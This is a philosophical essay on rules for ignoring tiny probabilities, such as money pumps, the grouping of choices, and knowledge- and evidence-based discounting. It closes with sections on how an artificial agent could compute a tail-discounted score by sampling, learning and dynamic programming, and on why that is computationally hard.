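Self-regulation, a rule Arif Ahmed proposed for agents with cyclic preferences, forbids options that may lead, through choices the agent would allow herself, to a result she would reject in a direct choice among all the results. Ahmed's cases don't involve chance, so Kosonen restates the rule in terms of plans. At the start, the agent's favourite plan is to refuse the fee and keep the even gamble. But if she refuses the fee, she will swap the even gamble later. Both paying and refusing therefore lead to plans she likes less, so the rule counts against both and gives her no guidance.

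A narrower rule forbids only paying for a plan that she could keep for free. Under this rule, she must refuse the fee but may swap later, so she finishes with the safe mixture. Against it, Kosonen has the exploiter offer the risky mixture at two prices to an agent who starts with the safe one. The cheaper version includes a later chance to pay a small charge to swap the even gamble for nothing. The other version costs twice as much and doesn't include that chance. The agent knows that she would accept the later swap, so she buys the more expensive version. The rule allows this because she didn't already own the risky mixture.

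She could instead avoid any plan whose mixture she could get for less. That rule stops this trade, but it no longer applies if the probabilities in the mixture on sale differ even slightly from those in the cheaper one. Kosonen also finds the rule arbitrary, since it forbids dominated plans but lets the agent end up with the safe mixture, which the agent likes even less. By ordinary expected value, however, the safe mixture is by far the best of the plans. The rule would benefit her by that measure in this case, although a discounter can't give that as her reason for adopting it.

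### Does being exploitable show that she is irrational?

One reply is that the agent could not have kept the risky mixture for free. Given what she would choose later, refusing to pay the fee would have led to the safe mixture. Kosonen answers that the argument is about the agent's preferences, so it doesn't help to defend them by saying that, given those preferences, she had no way to avoid paying.

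The sums are also small. The agent will pay at most about one cent in this pump, because the risky mixture gives her only an extra 0.01 chance of winning $1. That chance has to be small because the loss is equally likely, and she must be able to ignore the loss. At Monton's threshold of 1 in 2 quadrillion, the prize would have to be about $20 trillion before she would pay a cent. The pump with the ticket can cost her far more than a cent, but at that threshold the jackpot would have to be more than five quintillion dollars before she would give up a sure $5,000. So neither pump is a practical threat to someone who uses a threshold like Monton's. This is a weak defence of the theory, though, because Pascal's Mugging, one of the main reasons for having a cutoff, is no more realistic. Kosonen herself holds that true principles of rationality should apply even in hypothetical cases.

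People who don't discount small probabilities can have this kind of problem too. Russell and Isaacs (2020) show in *Infinite Prospects* that people whose preferences give rise to the St. Petersburg paradox violate an infinite version of Independence, which covers mixtures of infinitely many gambles. Kosonen notes that money pumps therefore threaten any agent with unbounded utilities, with or without a cutoff. This weakens the case for expected utility theory as the safe alternative, but discounters get into trouble in a simpler case, with only two choices and three possible payoffs.

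Kosonen also has an objection that doesn't involve exploitation. Suppose the agent can commit in advance, at no cost, to keeping the even gamble if she reaches it. Under both rules, she should do so, because she then holds the risky mixture. She therefore commits before she can learn whether the number is above 2, and so avoids free information that an expected utility maximizer would use to escape the loss.

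In a footnote, she concedes that a discounter may call this objection circular, since condemning the commitment may amount to condemning the preference for the risky mixture. That seems right, but it doesn't help the discounter much, because the preference looks bad even apart from the commitment. The discounter accepts a 1% chance of unlimited loss in return for a 1% chance of a dollar, in a comparison where the threshold was supposed to exclude small chances.

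### Many small risks

So far the agent has faced one gamble in several steps. She may also face many separate gambles, each with a risk small enough to ignore. If a man of 56 ignores Buffon's 1 in 10,000 chance of dying each day for a year, he ignores a chance of about 3.6% of dying that year.

In a 2016 article in *Mind*, Yoaav Isaacs argued against neglecting small probabilities. Kosonen reports that Isaacs raised a problem about choices made over time, and that Smith (2016) and Monton (2019) both replied that an agent should evaluate relevantly similar choices together. On that view, the man of 56 should ask whether the risk of living this way, rather than today's risk alone, is below the threshold.

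Another invented example shows how the reply works. A button pays $1 with probability 0.99 and otherwise costs $1,000, so each press loses about $9 on average. With t at 0.02, both stochastic and tail discounting ignore the possible loss on a single press. An agent who judges one press at a time will therefore press the button 60 times, with a 45% chance of at least one $1,000 loss. If she judges all 60 presses together, that risk is far above the threshold and she refuses.

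But she could also divide the 60 presses into smaller groups:

| How she groups 60 presses | Chance of a loss in each group | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| One at a time | 0.01 | Press 60 times |
| In pairs | 0.0199 | Press 60 times |
| In threes | 0.0297 | Never press |
| All together | 0.45 | Never press |

Grouping the presses in threes instead of pairs reverses her verdict on every press, although the button and the number of presses stay the same. This is the Outcome Individuation Problem again, applied to choices instead of outcomes. Stochastic and tail discounting can't remove it, because they apply to the outcomes of a given gamble, and the agent still has to decide how many presses that gamble includes.

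### What fixes the group?

According to Kosonen, Smith and Monton group choices that are relevantly similar, so the button presses belong together. An agent could instead face 60 different activities, such as lending a neighbour a camera or leaving a bicycle unlocked, each with the same small benefit and the same independent 0.01 chance of costing $1,000. Her prospects would be the same as with the button. If similarity means that the activities look alike, she now has 60 groups of one and accepts every risk. If it means that they have similar effects on her money, she still has one group. An exact definition of "relevantly" is needed to determine which reading applies, just as Individuation by Preference was needed to determine when two outcomes were the same, but nobody has given one.

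The grouping is harder to keep fixed when the presses are spread over time. Suppose that the agent may press up to 60 times and plans ahead. With t at 0.02, her best plan is to press twice, because a third press would bring the total risk above the threshold. Suppose she does so and wins both times. If she now considers only the 58 presses that remain, she has the same reason to press twice more, and then twice again. She ends up pressing all 60 times, even though each of her plans was to stop after two.

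She can stop only if she is resolute, which here means counting the presses she has already survived even though they can no longer harm her. Judging choices together therefore gives no protection against the money pump, a limitation that Kosonen notes without explaining. The agent in the pump can treat her two choices as a single package, and the best package is to refuse the fee and keep the even gamble. But to carry it out, she must make the same choice that made resolute choice look unreasonable.

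Beckstead and Thomas open their article with a longer series. A dying person has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999, then for one that gives a hundred years with probability 0.999², and so on through 50,000 trades. The last ticket gives 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years, but with a probability of less than one in 10²¹.

Each trade adds a risk of at most 0.001. An agent with a cutoff t of 0.02 who judges the trades one at a time, ignoring that risk each time, makes all 50,000 trades and almost certainly dies that night. If she instead uses stochastic discounting and judges each ticket by its overall chance of working, she stops after 3,910 trades, when that chance is just above 0.02. She still has a 98% chance of dying that night.

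The natural way to avoid drawing arbitrary lines is to make the group as large as possible, up to all the choices of a lifetime. In *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value*, Zhao argues that this leads away from special attitudes to risk altogether. He holds that all but the most risk-averse agents, when they consider the larger series a decision belongs to, would prefer always to choose the option with the highest expected value. Insofar as our preference about the whole series should determine each choice, we should then maximize expected value every time. A discounter who defends herself by appealing to the series has accepted part of this argument, and she needs a reason to reject its conclusion.

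She can point out that some chances stay negligible over a whole lifetime, as in the 20 million ruinous offers with a one-in-a-googolplex chance of success. But evaluating more choices together can also raise small chances above the threshold. Suppose that Pascal uses Monton's threshold and meets six unconnected strangers, each with an independent one in ten quadrillion chance of being able to give him a thousand quadrillion happy days in exchange for one. Each offer is negligible by itself, but the chance that at least one stranger can deliver is about 6 in 10 quadrillion, which is above the threshold of 5 in 10 quadrillion. If he uses stochastic discounting and must accept or refuse the offers as a group, he accepts all six.

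## Can evidence, rather than probability alone, decide what to ignore?

Suppose a fair lottery has ten quadrillion tickets and a prize of a thousand quadrillion happy days. A ticket offers the same prize as Pascal's mugger, with the same probability, so the two have equal value under every rule discussed so far. But the evidence for them is very different. One ticket is certain to win, and it could be any of them, whereas Pascal has only the mugger's word that he has magical powers. Under a rule that took evidence into account, Pascal might be able to ignore the mugger's promise without also ignoring the ticket.

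In their simplest form, such rules pick out a set of states, K, that the agent takes seriously. She supposes that the true state is in K and then maximizes expected utility, as a state discounter does with the states that pass her threshold. Under these rules, though, a state can belong to K however improbable it is. If the evidence alone determines K, the set doesn't depend on which options are available. The agent's preferences at any one time then contain no cycles, and adding an option can't reverse her ranking of the others.

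Splitting makes no difference only if two conditions hold. First, if the agent may ignore a possibility, she may ignore every part of it. Second, if she may ignore each of two possibilities, she may ignore the possibility that one or the other is true. A probability cutoff meets the first condition but not the second, which is why Boris could ignore "veers east" and "veers west" separately but not together.

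### Conditionalizing on knowledge

Kosonen, in *Tiny probabilities of great value*, describes a rule called Knowledge-Based Discounting, on which an agent first conditionalizes on K, the set of all states compatible with her knowledge, and then maximizes expected utility. Fassio and Gao, in *Do We Really Need a Knowledge-Based Decision Theory?*, attribute part of the appeal to the natural thought that a rational person lets her knowledge settle which option looks best. Pascal plausibly knows that the stranger won't deliver, so under this rule he keeps his money.

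The lottery is a harder case because many philosophers deny that anyone knows before the draw that her ticket will lose, however likely that is. If they are right, K includes every ticket, and the rule treats the ticket differently from the promise. But K then also includes every possible length of the St. Petersburg game, so the game's expected value is infinite again. Kosonen points out in her thesis that the rule avoids fanaticism in all cases only if people can have knowledge about lotteries. She cites Frank Hong, who defends the rule for the St. Petersburg game.

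If such knowledge is possible, both conditions hold. Someone who knows that neither of two things will happen can infer that the first won't, and someone who knows separately that each won't happen can infer that neither will. But suppose ticket 7 is going to win a lottery with 1,000 tickets. The agent can't know that ticket 7 will lose, because that is false. If she knows that each of the other 999 will lose, she can infer that ticket 7 will win and bet everything she owns on it. To avoid this, a defender must deny either that she knows these things or that she can combine them. If she can't combine them, what she may ignore again depends on how the outcomes are described, because she may ignore each ticket by itself but not all 999 together.

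Kosonen also gives a money pump, and cites an unpublished manuscript she wrote with Tomi Francis, *Ignore outlandish possibilities*, on the rule's vulnerability. One lottery ticket pays a great prize if the player guesses all seven numbers, and another pays a modest prize if she guesses at least five. The player knows that the first ticket will win nothing but doesn't know this about the second.

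Kosonen gives no figures, but suppose the player picks seven numbers out of 40 and knows something only if its chance of being false is below 1 in 20,000. Her chance of guessing all seven is about 1 in 18.6 million, and of guessing at least five about 1 in 1,650. If she learns that she has guessed at least five, the chance that she has guessed all seven rises to 1 in 11,320, so she no longer knows that the first ticket is worthless.

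The player holds the second ticket, and someone will offer to exchange it for the first if she guesses at least five numbers. She foresees that she would accept, but for now she regards the first ticket as worthless. She therefore pays to cancel the offer, even though she could have kept the second ticket for free.

Kosonen suggests in a footnote that this might be prevented by the KK principle, which says that anyone who knows something also knows that she knows it. According to Kosonen, the principle implies that an agent can't know something while being unsure whether she will lose that knowledge. The player doesn't know that she won't guess five numbers, so she doesn't know that the first ticket will lose, and the possibility that it wins counts after all.

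This escape has a drawback in the St. Petersburg game. Suppose an agent claims to know that the coin won't land tails 50 times in a row. She would no longer know this after 45 tails, because the chance of five more is 1 in 32. She must therefore already know that there won't be 45 tails in a row. By the same reasoning, she must know that there won't be 40, and so on down to five. But she doesn't know that the first five tosses won't all be tails, so she doesn't know that there won't be 50 tails in a row.

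What an agent knows may also depend on how she learns about a risk. Barrington notes that a driver with a safe car could claim to know that he won't kill anyone on his way to the store. Barrington replies with a case in which the driver learns of a small chance that someone has secretly swapped his car for a dangerous one. It is then less clear that he knows he won't kill anyone, even if the possible swap adds less risk than ordinary traffic.

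The rule can also make an agent reckless, because it treats whatever she knows as certain. She may know what she had for breakfast, but she shouldn't bet her house on it to win a penny. Some philosophers reply that people know less when more is at stake. She would then no longer know what she had for breakfast when her house is at stake, so the rule wouldn't favor the bet. But Pascal might also lose his knowledge if the mugger promises him more.

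### Ignoring the outlandish

Another approach is to ask how far-fetched a possibility is. In *Waging War on Pascal's Mugger*, Kaczmarek compares two offers that each cost pocket change. A shifty man promises to use magic to save a quadrillion people in another dimension. A warlord promises to release medicine that would save millions of children if it snows in Los Angeles at dawn seven days from now. Kaczmarek stipulates that the offers have the same expected value. He would refuse the first and accept the second, and he looks for a principle that permits this.

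His first proposal is that the agent may ignore any world beyond a certain distance from the actual one. A world is far away if she would have to greatly change her best understanding of the world to accept it. Ten heads in a row are improbable but close, because each toss only has to land one way instead of the other. A world in which invisible goblins do the work of gravity is far away, since she would be wrong about the laws of nature. So is a world in which she is a brain in a vat, even if that breaks no laws. If every world has a fixed distance, this test meets both conditions, and it lets her ignore magic but not lottery tickets.

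But she may be unsure which model of the world is correct. Kaczmarek considers averaging a possibility's distance over the models, weighted by how far she believes each, and rejects the idea because of cases like this one:

| | Model 1 (credence 0.49) | Model 2 (credence 0.49) | Model 3 (credence 0.02) | Average distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First event | 1 | 200 | 200 | 102.49 |
| Second event | 100 | 100 | 1 | 98.02 |
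| Third event | 200 | 1 | 200 | 102.49 |

If she may ignore anything at a distance above 100, she ignores the first and third events and treats the second as certain, even though the only model that supports the second has a credence of 0.02.

In Kaczmarek's final version, an event is outlandish if it happens only in models that the agent barely believes and that together receive a tiny share of her credence. The mugger's magic is outlandish in this sense, but snow in Los Angeles is not, because it happens, though rarely, in models she believes.

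This brings back small probabilities as the credences of models. Irrelevant coin tosses still make no difference, because "the magic works and the coin lands heads" happens in the same models as "the magic works". But splitting an event between models can change its status. Suppose a physicist considering whether to switch on a new device has a credence of 0.5 in a theory on which it is harmless and 0.0005 in each of 1,000 rival theories, each predicting a different disaster. Each disaster is outlandish on its own, but a disaster of some kind is not, since its probability is 0.5. If she lists the disasters separately, she ignores them all and switches the device on. She could group equally bad disasters, but that wouldn't help if each would kill a different number of people, as in Doris's case.

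Kaczmarek argues that fanatics are no more threatened by muggers than anyone else is, but he doesn't try to refute fanaticism. His agent may still have to give up a great deal for a ticket in an enormous fair lottery. A mugger can begin with an ordinary story, but if he keeps raising his promise, he will eventually claim more than any individual could realistically do. The agent may then ignore him, though Kaczmarek leans towards letting her gamble on fantastic possibilities if she wants to.

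### Ignoring departures from the normal

Kaczmarek compares his proposal with *Decision Theory and De Minimis Risk* by Martin Smith (not the Nicholas Smith who defended discounting in 2014). Both use a test of far-fetchedness that isn't based on probability, but Martin Smith's test concerns what is normal. In his wider work on evidence, he counts an event as abnormal if it would need a special explanation. A stranger having magical powers would be abnormal in this sense, but ticket 7 winning a fair lottery would not, because some ticket had to win.

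A possibility is only as abnormal as the most normal way for it to come true. So if two possibilities are each abnormal enough to ignore, the possibility that at least one of them is true is too. Splitting a possibility into smaller ones therefore doesn't change whether an agent ignores it, but she may have to ignore something likely. Suppose a machine has 1,000 independent parts, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing this year, and any failure would call for an explanation. An agent who ignores each failure must also ignore the possibility that at least one part fails, which has a probability of 63%. The knowledge rule can have the same result if she knows of each part that it will work.

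A defender might say that with so many parts, it is normal for one of them to fail. That is plausible, but then the agent may ignore each failure separately and not all of them together, so what she may ignore again depends on how the outcomes are described. Any test of this kind either sets no limit on the total probability that the agent ignores or violates the second condition.

She could avoid this by combining normality with a cutoff. She would ignore possibilities in order, starting with the most abnormal, and stop before their total probability reaches t. She would ignore equally abnormal possibilities either all together or not at all, so in a fair lottery she would count every ticket. If an outcome is less normal the more parts of the machine fail, then with t at 0.01 she would ignore only the possibility that five or more parts fail, which has a probability of about 0.004.

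Even then, people have to agree about what is normal. As Kaczmarek reads him, Martin Smith would let an agent ignore the chance of snow in Los Angeles. So two tests that both let an agent ignore the mugger can give different answers about whether to take a chance on saving millions of children. Kaczmarek also suspects that his own account works better when the agent is unsure what counts as normal.

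### When the model itself is in doubt

Rethink Priorities distinguishes two sources of small probabilities. At a well-run casino, the chance that a roulette wheel lands on red is 18/38, or about 0.47. At an unfamiliar casino, a gambler might think it equally likely that the wheel is fair or that it always lands on black, which lowers the probability of red to about 0.24. The first figure comes from a model she trusts, while the second also reflects her doubt about which model is true.

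The proposal is to round down a low probability only when our evidence is too coarse to support an exact figure, as it often is for very unlikely hypotheses. An exact figure without that support can't rationally guide our choices. The chances of winning a lottery or getting a long run of tails are known exactly, so they count. The probabilities that the mugger is honest and that rocks are conscious and need our help are candidates for rounding down.

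This makes the threshold less arbitrary, because it depends on where the evidence stops distinguishing between probabilities. It also helps with the asteroid case, because if each defence system has a known chance of success, its operator has no reason on this view to ignore that chance, however small.

A probability isn't zero just because it is hard to estimate. If Pascal can't tell whether the mugger's chance of being honest is one in a trillion or one in a trillion trillion, the offer could be worth very little or a great deal. That may make it permissible to refuse, a weaker conclusion that Rethink Priorities allows for. It is less clear why he should treat the chance as zero.

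Splitting is a problem too, because evidence often supports a general claim better than any specific version of it. Accident records might support a 10% chance that a new type of aircraft has some dangerous fault, but no definite figure for any one of 1,000 possible faults. An engineer who rounds the probability of each fault down to zero therefore ignores a 10% risk.

### Does dominance fail again?

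If the agent uses the same K for every option, a dominating option never ranks below the one it dominates, but the two tie if they differ only in states outside K. Rethink Priorities describes a choice between two free missile launchers, one with a 1 in a billion chance of stopping an asteroid and the other with a 1 in 2 billion chance. An agent who has rounded both chances down to zero treats the launchers as equal. To prefer the better one, she must consult the probabilities she set aside. Rethink Priorities asks why, if those probabilities matter to that choice, they shouldn't also matter when she decides whether to take a launcher at all.

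The evidence-based rules would count the known chances in the example, but these rules have the same difficulty with two free amulets, one of which is slightly more likely than the other to ward off an evil spell. As before, ordinary expected utility could break ties, but then magic would decide every exact tie. If two charities were equally good in every state that Pascal takes seriously, he would have to give to the one the mugger recommended.

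### Ruling out acts

Barrington suggests not ignoring any states. In cases of absolute duty, he proposes that the agent calculate each act's total probability of violating the duty and rule out any act whose probability is too high. She then chooses the remaining act with the highest expected value.

Suppose the limit is 0.003. If Boris fires his missile, the probability that he kills civilians is 0.004, whether or not he distinguishes east from west. For Doris it is 0.002 + 0.002 = 0.004, so neither may fire. Firing a missile that has a 90% chance of hitting one of 301 buildings is also forbidden. Morris's probability is 0.0029, so he may test his missile however many prizes someone offers him, provided that the benefits outweigh the expected harm.

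The proposal also handles the trumpeter case. With a limit of 1/350, he may play, because the chance that Leonard is home is only 1/365. He still counts that possibility when he calculates expected value, so he can also accept the excellent bet on it. We no longer need to assign infinite disvalue to breaking the promise, because the limit already makes the duty absolute.

Its developed form, which Barrington calls Filtered Maximization, limits expected duty value instead of probability. The agent gives each violation a negative value according to how serious it is, multiplies that value by the violation's probability and adds up the results. If killing one person has a duty value of −10 million and the limit is −1,000, she may accept at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing one person, but not the same chance of killing billions. The total is a probability-weighted sum, like expected utility,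 so splitting a state doesn't change it.

Barrington acknowledges several drawbacks of his rule. Suppose the limit is a 0.05 chance of killing someone. An act that carries a 0.04 chance is permissible by itself, but not if there is a further 0.02 chance that the agent will kill someone whatever she does. This violates Independence, though Barrington thinks anyone who believes in absolute duties should expect it. His rule can also recommend an act that turns out worse, by the absolutist's own standards, in every state.

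He finds another result harder to justify. Suppose an agent points a gun at someone, with 99 of its 100 chambers loaded. Pulling the trigger is forbidden, even if there is a small chance that it would save many lives. But if she tosses five coins and pulls the trigger only if they all land heads, the chance that she kills is about 0.03. That is within the limit, so with enough lives at stake she should do it. If she judges each such gamble separately, she could take 25 of them and would more likely than not kill someone. The filter therefore doesn't specify how to group choices.

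Outside duty-based ethics, it is unclear what the filter should exclude. Pascal violates no duty by paying the mugger. Barrington suggests ruling out acts that are too unlikely to secure some amount of money, and leaves the details to future work. Suppose a gamble must offer at least a 1 in 10 chance of ending up ahead. A player may then pay $10 for the St. Petersburg game, because her chance of winning more than that is 1 in 8, but not $20, because her chance falls to 1 in 16. But the same rule would forbid fire insurance, since most buyers never get their money back.

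The mugger can also get past such a filter. Along with his promise of a thousand quadrillion happy days, he could offer to toss a coin and give Pascal eleven livres if it lands heads. Paying ten livres would then have an even chance of leaving Pascal ahead, so that option passes the filter. At the next stage Pascal ignores no possibilities, and the tiny chance of a vast reward again makes paying the better choice.

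## Could an artificial agent compute a verdict that does not depend on the description?

A designer who wants a machine to follow a probability cutoff has to specify exactly what the machine should calculate. Even a rule that gives a single verdict on each choice may take too long for any computer to apply, or be impossible for any program to apply. Tail discounting is the best rule to test because it needs no zero point and its scores don't change when outcomes are split more finely.

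### What the agent needs to be given

The tail score depends on four inputs, and the machine's representation of the world or its designer's choices can affect each one.

| Input | Where the representation enters |
|---|---|
| Probabilities | They come from the machine's model, and the parts of an event must add up to the whole |
| Utility of each final outcome | The machine can value only the differences that its model records |
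| Scope of the prospect | Someone decides where a gamble begins and ends, and whether it includes past gains and background prospects |
| Threshold t | No data fix it, so the designer has to choose it |

The proof that splitting makes no difference assumes that the probabilities of the parts add up to the probability of the whole. A learned model's estimates may not add up this way. Suppose software for Boris's missile estimates a probability of 0.002 for veering east, 0.002 for veering west, and 0.003 for any malfunction. The score then depends on whether the software uses the two separate estimates or the single one.

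The proof also doesn't cover a model that is too coarse. Suppose a machine facing the urn distinguishes only winning balls from blanks, and values a winning ball at the average prize of $19.60. With t at 0.015, it values the urn at 0.485 × 19.60/0.97 = $9.80, which is the ordinary expected value. The correct tail score is $5.98. The cutoff has no effect because the machine averages the large prizes with the small ones before trimming. Its model must separate any two outcomes that differ in utility, though it can be as much finer as the designer likes.

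The choice of scope arises in practice in reinforcement learning, where a machine learns by trial and error from rewards. Designers often divide its experience into episodes and score each episode as a whole. They could treat sixty presses of the risky button as one episode or as sixty, and the verdict depends on which they choose.

### Sorting and trimming

If these inputs are fixed and the list of outcomes is finite, the calculation is easy. The machine sorts the outcomes from worst to best and lays their probabilities end to end along a line from 0 to 1. It then multiplies each outcome's utility by the length of the part of its segment that lies between t and 1 − t, adds up the results, and divides by 1 − 2t.

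The same method appears in work by Alipour-Vaezi, Zhong and Khodadadian (2026), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with Smoothed Quantile Objectives*. Their score averages the results over an interval that ends at a chosen position in the ordering. If the interval ends at 1 − t and has length 1 − 2t, this is the tail score. For the urn, the segments are:

| Prize | Segment | Length between 0.015 and 0.985 |
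|---|---|---|
| $0 | 0 to 0.50 | 0.485 |
| $10 | 0.50 to 0.98 | 0.480 |
| $200 | 0.98 to 0.99 | 0.005 |
| $300 | 0.99 to 1 | 0 |

Sorting is the slowest step, and an ordinary computer can sort a million outcomes in about a second.

Rounding can still make the verdict depend on the description. Computers usually store decimals inexactly, so if the machine lists the 48 balls that pay $10 separately, their probabilities may not add up to exactly 0.48. This matters when two options should tie, as A and B did at about 5.11. A rounding error could put A ahead, and the machine would then never apply the tiebreaker that favours B. It can avoid this by calculating with exact fractions, provided that its probabilities and utilities are all fractions.

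### When the agent can only sample

Often a machine has no list of outcomes but can simulate a gamble many times. In n simulations, a tail of probability t comes up about nt times, with a typical error of about √(nt). The relative error is therefore about

√(nt)/(nt) = 1/√(nt).

For an error of 10%, nt must be 100, so the machine needs 100/t simulations.

| Threshold | Simulations needed | Time at a million per second |
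|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 100,000 | 0.1 seconds |
| Buffon's, 1 in 10,000 | 1 million | 1 second |
| Condorcet's, 1 in 144,768 | about 14.5 million | about 14 seconds |
| Monton's, 1 in 2 quadrillion | 2 × 10¹⁷ | about 6,300 years |

Even a 10% error in the tail can make the estimated score wrong by as much as the score itself. Suppose t is 0.001 and a gamble has a 0.0011 chance of paying $1,000,000. Its tail score is about $100. In 100,000 simulations the machine gets about 110 wins, give or take 10, and discards the best 100 results. That leaves about 10 wins, also give or take 10, so its estimate is typically off by about $100. Nearly one time in five, it gets 100 wins or fewer and its estimate is zero.

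More simulations would fix this for tail discounting, but not always for stochastic discounting, because the stochastic score jumps at the threshold. If the chance of winning is exactly at the threshold of 0.001, the stochastic score is $1,000. But however long the runs are, the observed frequency of wins falls slightly below 0.001 in about half of them, and the machine then scores the gamble at $0.

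A machine that runs too few simulations in effect uses a higher threshold than the one it adopted. Suppose it adopts Monton's threshold and runs a billion simulations. It should then count an outcome with a probability of one in a trillion, but there is a 99.9% chance that the outcome will never appear in its simulations. It could instead deliberately simulate the rare event and correct for the oversampling. But it would need to know already how the event would come about and how probable each step is, and no feasible amount of experience could check an overall probability near one in 10¹⁵.

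### Learning the score from data

The tail score has the same form as range value at risk in finance, so statisticians have studied how to estimate it. It is attractive partly because a few extreme observations can't dominate it. *Making heads or tails of systemic risk measures* (2022) uses a method from a 2010 paper by Cont, Deguest and Scandolo to measure how far one extreme observation moves an estimate. The effect grows in proportion to the loss for an average of the worst results, but levels off for a single quantile.

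The tail score behaves like the quantile in this respect. With 1,000 observations and t at 0.01, the machine discards ten from each end. If someone replaces one ordinary observation with a gain of ten billion dollars, the plain average rises by about ten million, but the trimmed average hardly moves.

The tail score is less convenient as a training target. Machine learning systems usually learn a quantity by minimizing a penalty for wrong predictions. The best prediction is the mean if the penalty is the squared error, and the median if it is the absolute error. No penalty makes the tail score the best prediction.

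To see why, suppose one did, and let t be 0.02. A ticket with a 0.03 chance of $1,000,000 has a tail score of $10,417, and so does a sure $10,417. Predicting $10,417 would minimize the average penalty for both, and therefore also for an even chance of getting either. But that mixture has a tail score of about $5,371.

Fissler and Ziegel's *Evaluating Range Value at Risk Forecasts* (2019) shows that a suitable penalty does exist if the system predicts three numbers together: the quantile at each end of the range it keeps, and the average between them. A machine can therefore learn tail scores, but only if it also learns the two cutoff points.

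### Planning several steps ahead

Most planning problems involve a series of actions. Researchers usually model them as Markov decision processes. At each step the agent is in some situation, chooses an action, receives a reward, and moves to a new situation with a probability that depends on the action. (The technical term for a situation is "state", but here a state is a way the world might be.)

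Dynamic programming solves such problems backwards. The planner finds the best action for every situation at the last step and stores that action's value. It then uses those values to find the best actions one step earlier, and so on back to the start. If the aim is to maximize the expected total reward, the planner needs to store only one number for each situation and step.

Which other scores can a planner maximize in this way? Marthe, Garivier and Vernade (2023), in *Beyond Average Return in Markov Decision Processes*, answer this for problems with a fixed number of steps and no discount on later rewards. They let the planner store the whole distribution of future rewards for each situation, but it still keeps only the action with the highest score. They prove that this finds the best plan in every problem only if the score meets two conditions:

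- Independence. If X scores higher than Y, mixing each of them with Z in the same proportions doesn't reverse the order. The planner needs this because it chooses an action for one situation without considering how likely that situation is or what would happen in the others.
- Translation. If X scores higher than Y, adding the same amount to every result of both doesn't reverse the order. The planner needs this because it chooses without considering how much reward it has already collected.

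Any continuous score that satisfies Independence ranks prospects in the same way as the expected value of some utility function. This is the classic theorem of von Neumann and Morgenstern. Translation then rules out all utility functions except straight lines and exponentials. The only continuous scores left, apart from rescaled versions that give the same ranking, are the expected total reward R and

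(1/λ) × log E[exp(λR)],

where E stands for the expected value and the number λ sets the agent's attitude to risk.

Tail discounting's score is continuous in the sense that the theorem requires, since the scores of two distributions differ by at most 1/(1 − 2t) times the average gap between their results at the same position in the ordering. The score satisfies Translation but violates Independence, as the example of the ticket behind a coin toss showed. A planner that works backwards and keeps only the action with the highest tail score may therefore miss the plan with the highest tail score.

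Stochastic discounting jumps at the threshold, so the theorem doesn't apply to it, but the two conditions still do. It also violates Independence. If it counts total value, it violates Translation too, which is why $2,000 in savings reversed a preference.

### A shortcut that gives the wrong answer

A planner can sometimes get around this limit by tracking more information. One method records how much reward the agent has collected so far. Another records which part of the distribution of results still matters, to determine how cautious to be in each situation. *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* (Hau, Delage and colleagues, 2023) shows that the second method fails for conditional value at risk, a popular score that averages the worst share of the results.

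In their counterexample, the score is the average result in the worst half of cases. The agent is equally likely to start in either of two situations. In the first, it can either play safe and get 0 or gamble, with a 0.4 chance of losing 50 and a 0.6 chance of winning 100. In the second, it always gets 10.

If the agent plans to gamble, the worst half consists of a 0.2 chance of losing 50 and a 0.3 chance of getting 10, so the average is −14. If it plans to play safe, the worst half is all zeros. The best achievable score is therefore 0, but the method gives 4.

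For a fixed plan, the method correctly takes the lowest average over every way of dividing the worst half between the two situations. The error arises in the search for the best plan, where the method chooses the best action for each division before taking the lowest of these values. That lowest value is 4, because both actions average 4 when 60% of the worst half comes from the first situation, and at least one of them averages more for every other division. But the agent can't change its action to suit the division. Gambling has its lowest average when the first situation's share is 40%, and playing safe has its lowest when that share is 100%.

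Hau and colleagues also prove that the method works for a single quantile. The planner then looks for the highest value over both actions and divisions, so the order doesn't matter. This doesn't show that it works for tail discounting. We can write the tail score in terms of two averages of worst results:

(1 − 2t) × T = (1 − t) × (average of the worst 1 − t) − t × (average of the worst t).

Each average on the right is a conditional value at risk, the score for which the shortcut fails. This is a reason to doubt that a similar method could work, but it does not prove that none could.

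Recording past rewards avoids the error that Hau and colleagues found. *Beyond CVaR* (2025) does this for spectral risk measures, which are weighted mixtures of worst-case averages. Its method doesn't directly cover the tail score, because these measures give the worst results at least as much weight as any others, while tail discounting gives them none.

### Exact planning and its cost

Alipour-Vaezi and colleagues give an exact method for finite problems with known probabilities. The planner keeps every distribution of rewards that some plan could produce, instead of only the best one for each situation. It then scores all the distributions available from the starting situation and chooses the one with the highest score. They prove that this finds the best plan for their family of scores, which includes the tail score. Since the planner has the full distributions, it could also apply the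 tiebreaker.

The amount of computation grows very quickly with the number of steps. Suppose an agent has two actions at each step and makes one of two observations after each action. A complete plan must specify an action for every possible series of observations. For five steps there are 2³¹ plans, or about two billion, and for ten steps there are 2¹⁰²³, or about 10³⁰⁸. Many plans may lead to the same distribution, but in some problems the number of different distributions also grows exponentially. Alipour-Vaezi and colleagues ran an experiment in which an agent has ten chances to sell an asset, and they used an approximation that limits how many distributions the planner keeps.

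The agent must also follow the stored plan. If it recalculates the tail score halfway through, it may prefer a different action, as the agent in the money pump did. Exact planning therefore amounts to resolute choice and has the drawbacks that Kosonen describes.

Even without any choices to make, the score can be hard to calculate. Alipour-Vaezi and colleagues prove that exact evaluation is PP-hard for their family of scores, even in problems with two situations and one action. A fast method would also give a fast method for every problem of the form "do more than half of these possibilities have a certain property?", and nobody expects one to exist. A result about a whole family doesn't show that each member is hard, but a separate argument covers tail discounting at any fixed threshold:

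1. Take n whole numbers, toss a fair coin for each, and add up the numbers whose coins land heads. Counting how many of the 2ⁿ combinations give a total of at most c is a well-known hard problem.
2. Build a game that sometimes pays this total, sometimes a much lower sum, and sometimes a much higher one. Set the chance of the low sum slightly below t, so that trimming removes all of it and also the lowest k totals.
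3. Lower the chance of the low sum until trimming removes exactly one more total, and raise the chance of the high sum to match. Everything else in the score is known, so the change in the score reveals that total.
4. Anyone who could calculate tail scores quickly could therefore look up the total at any place in the ordering. By repeatedly halving the range, they could find how many totals are at most c in about n steps.

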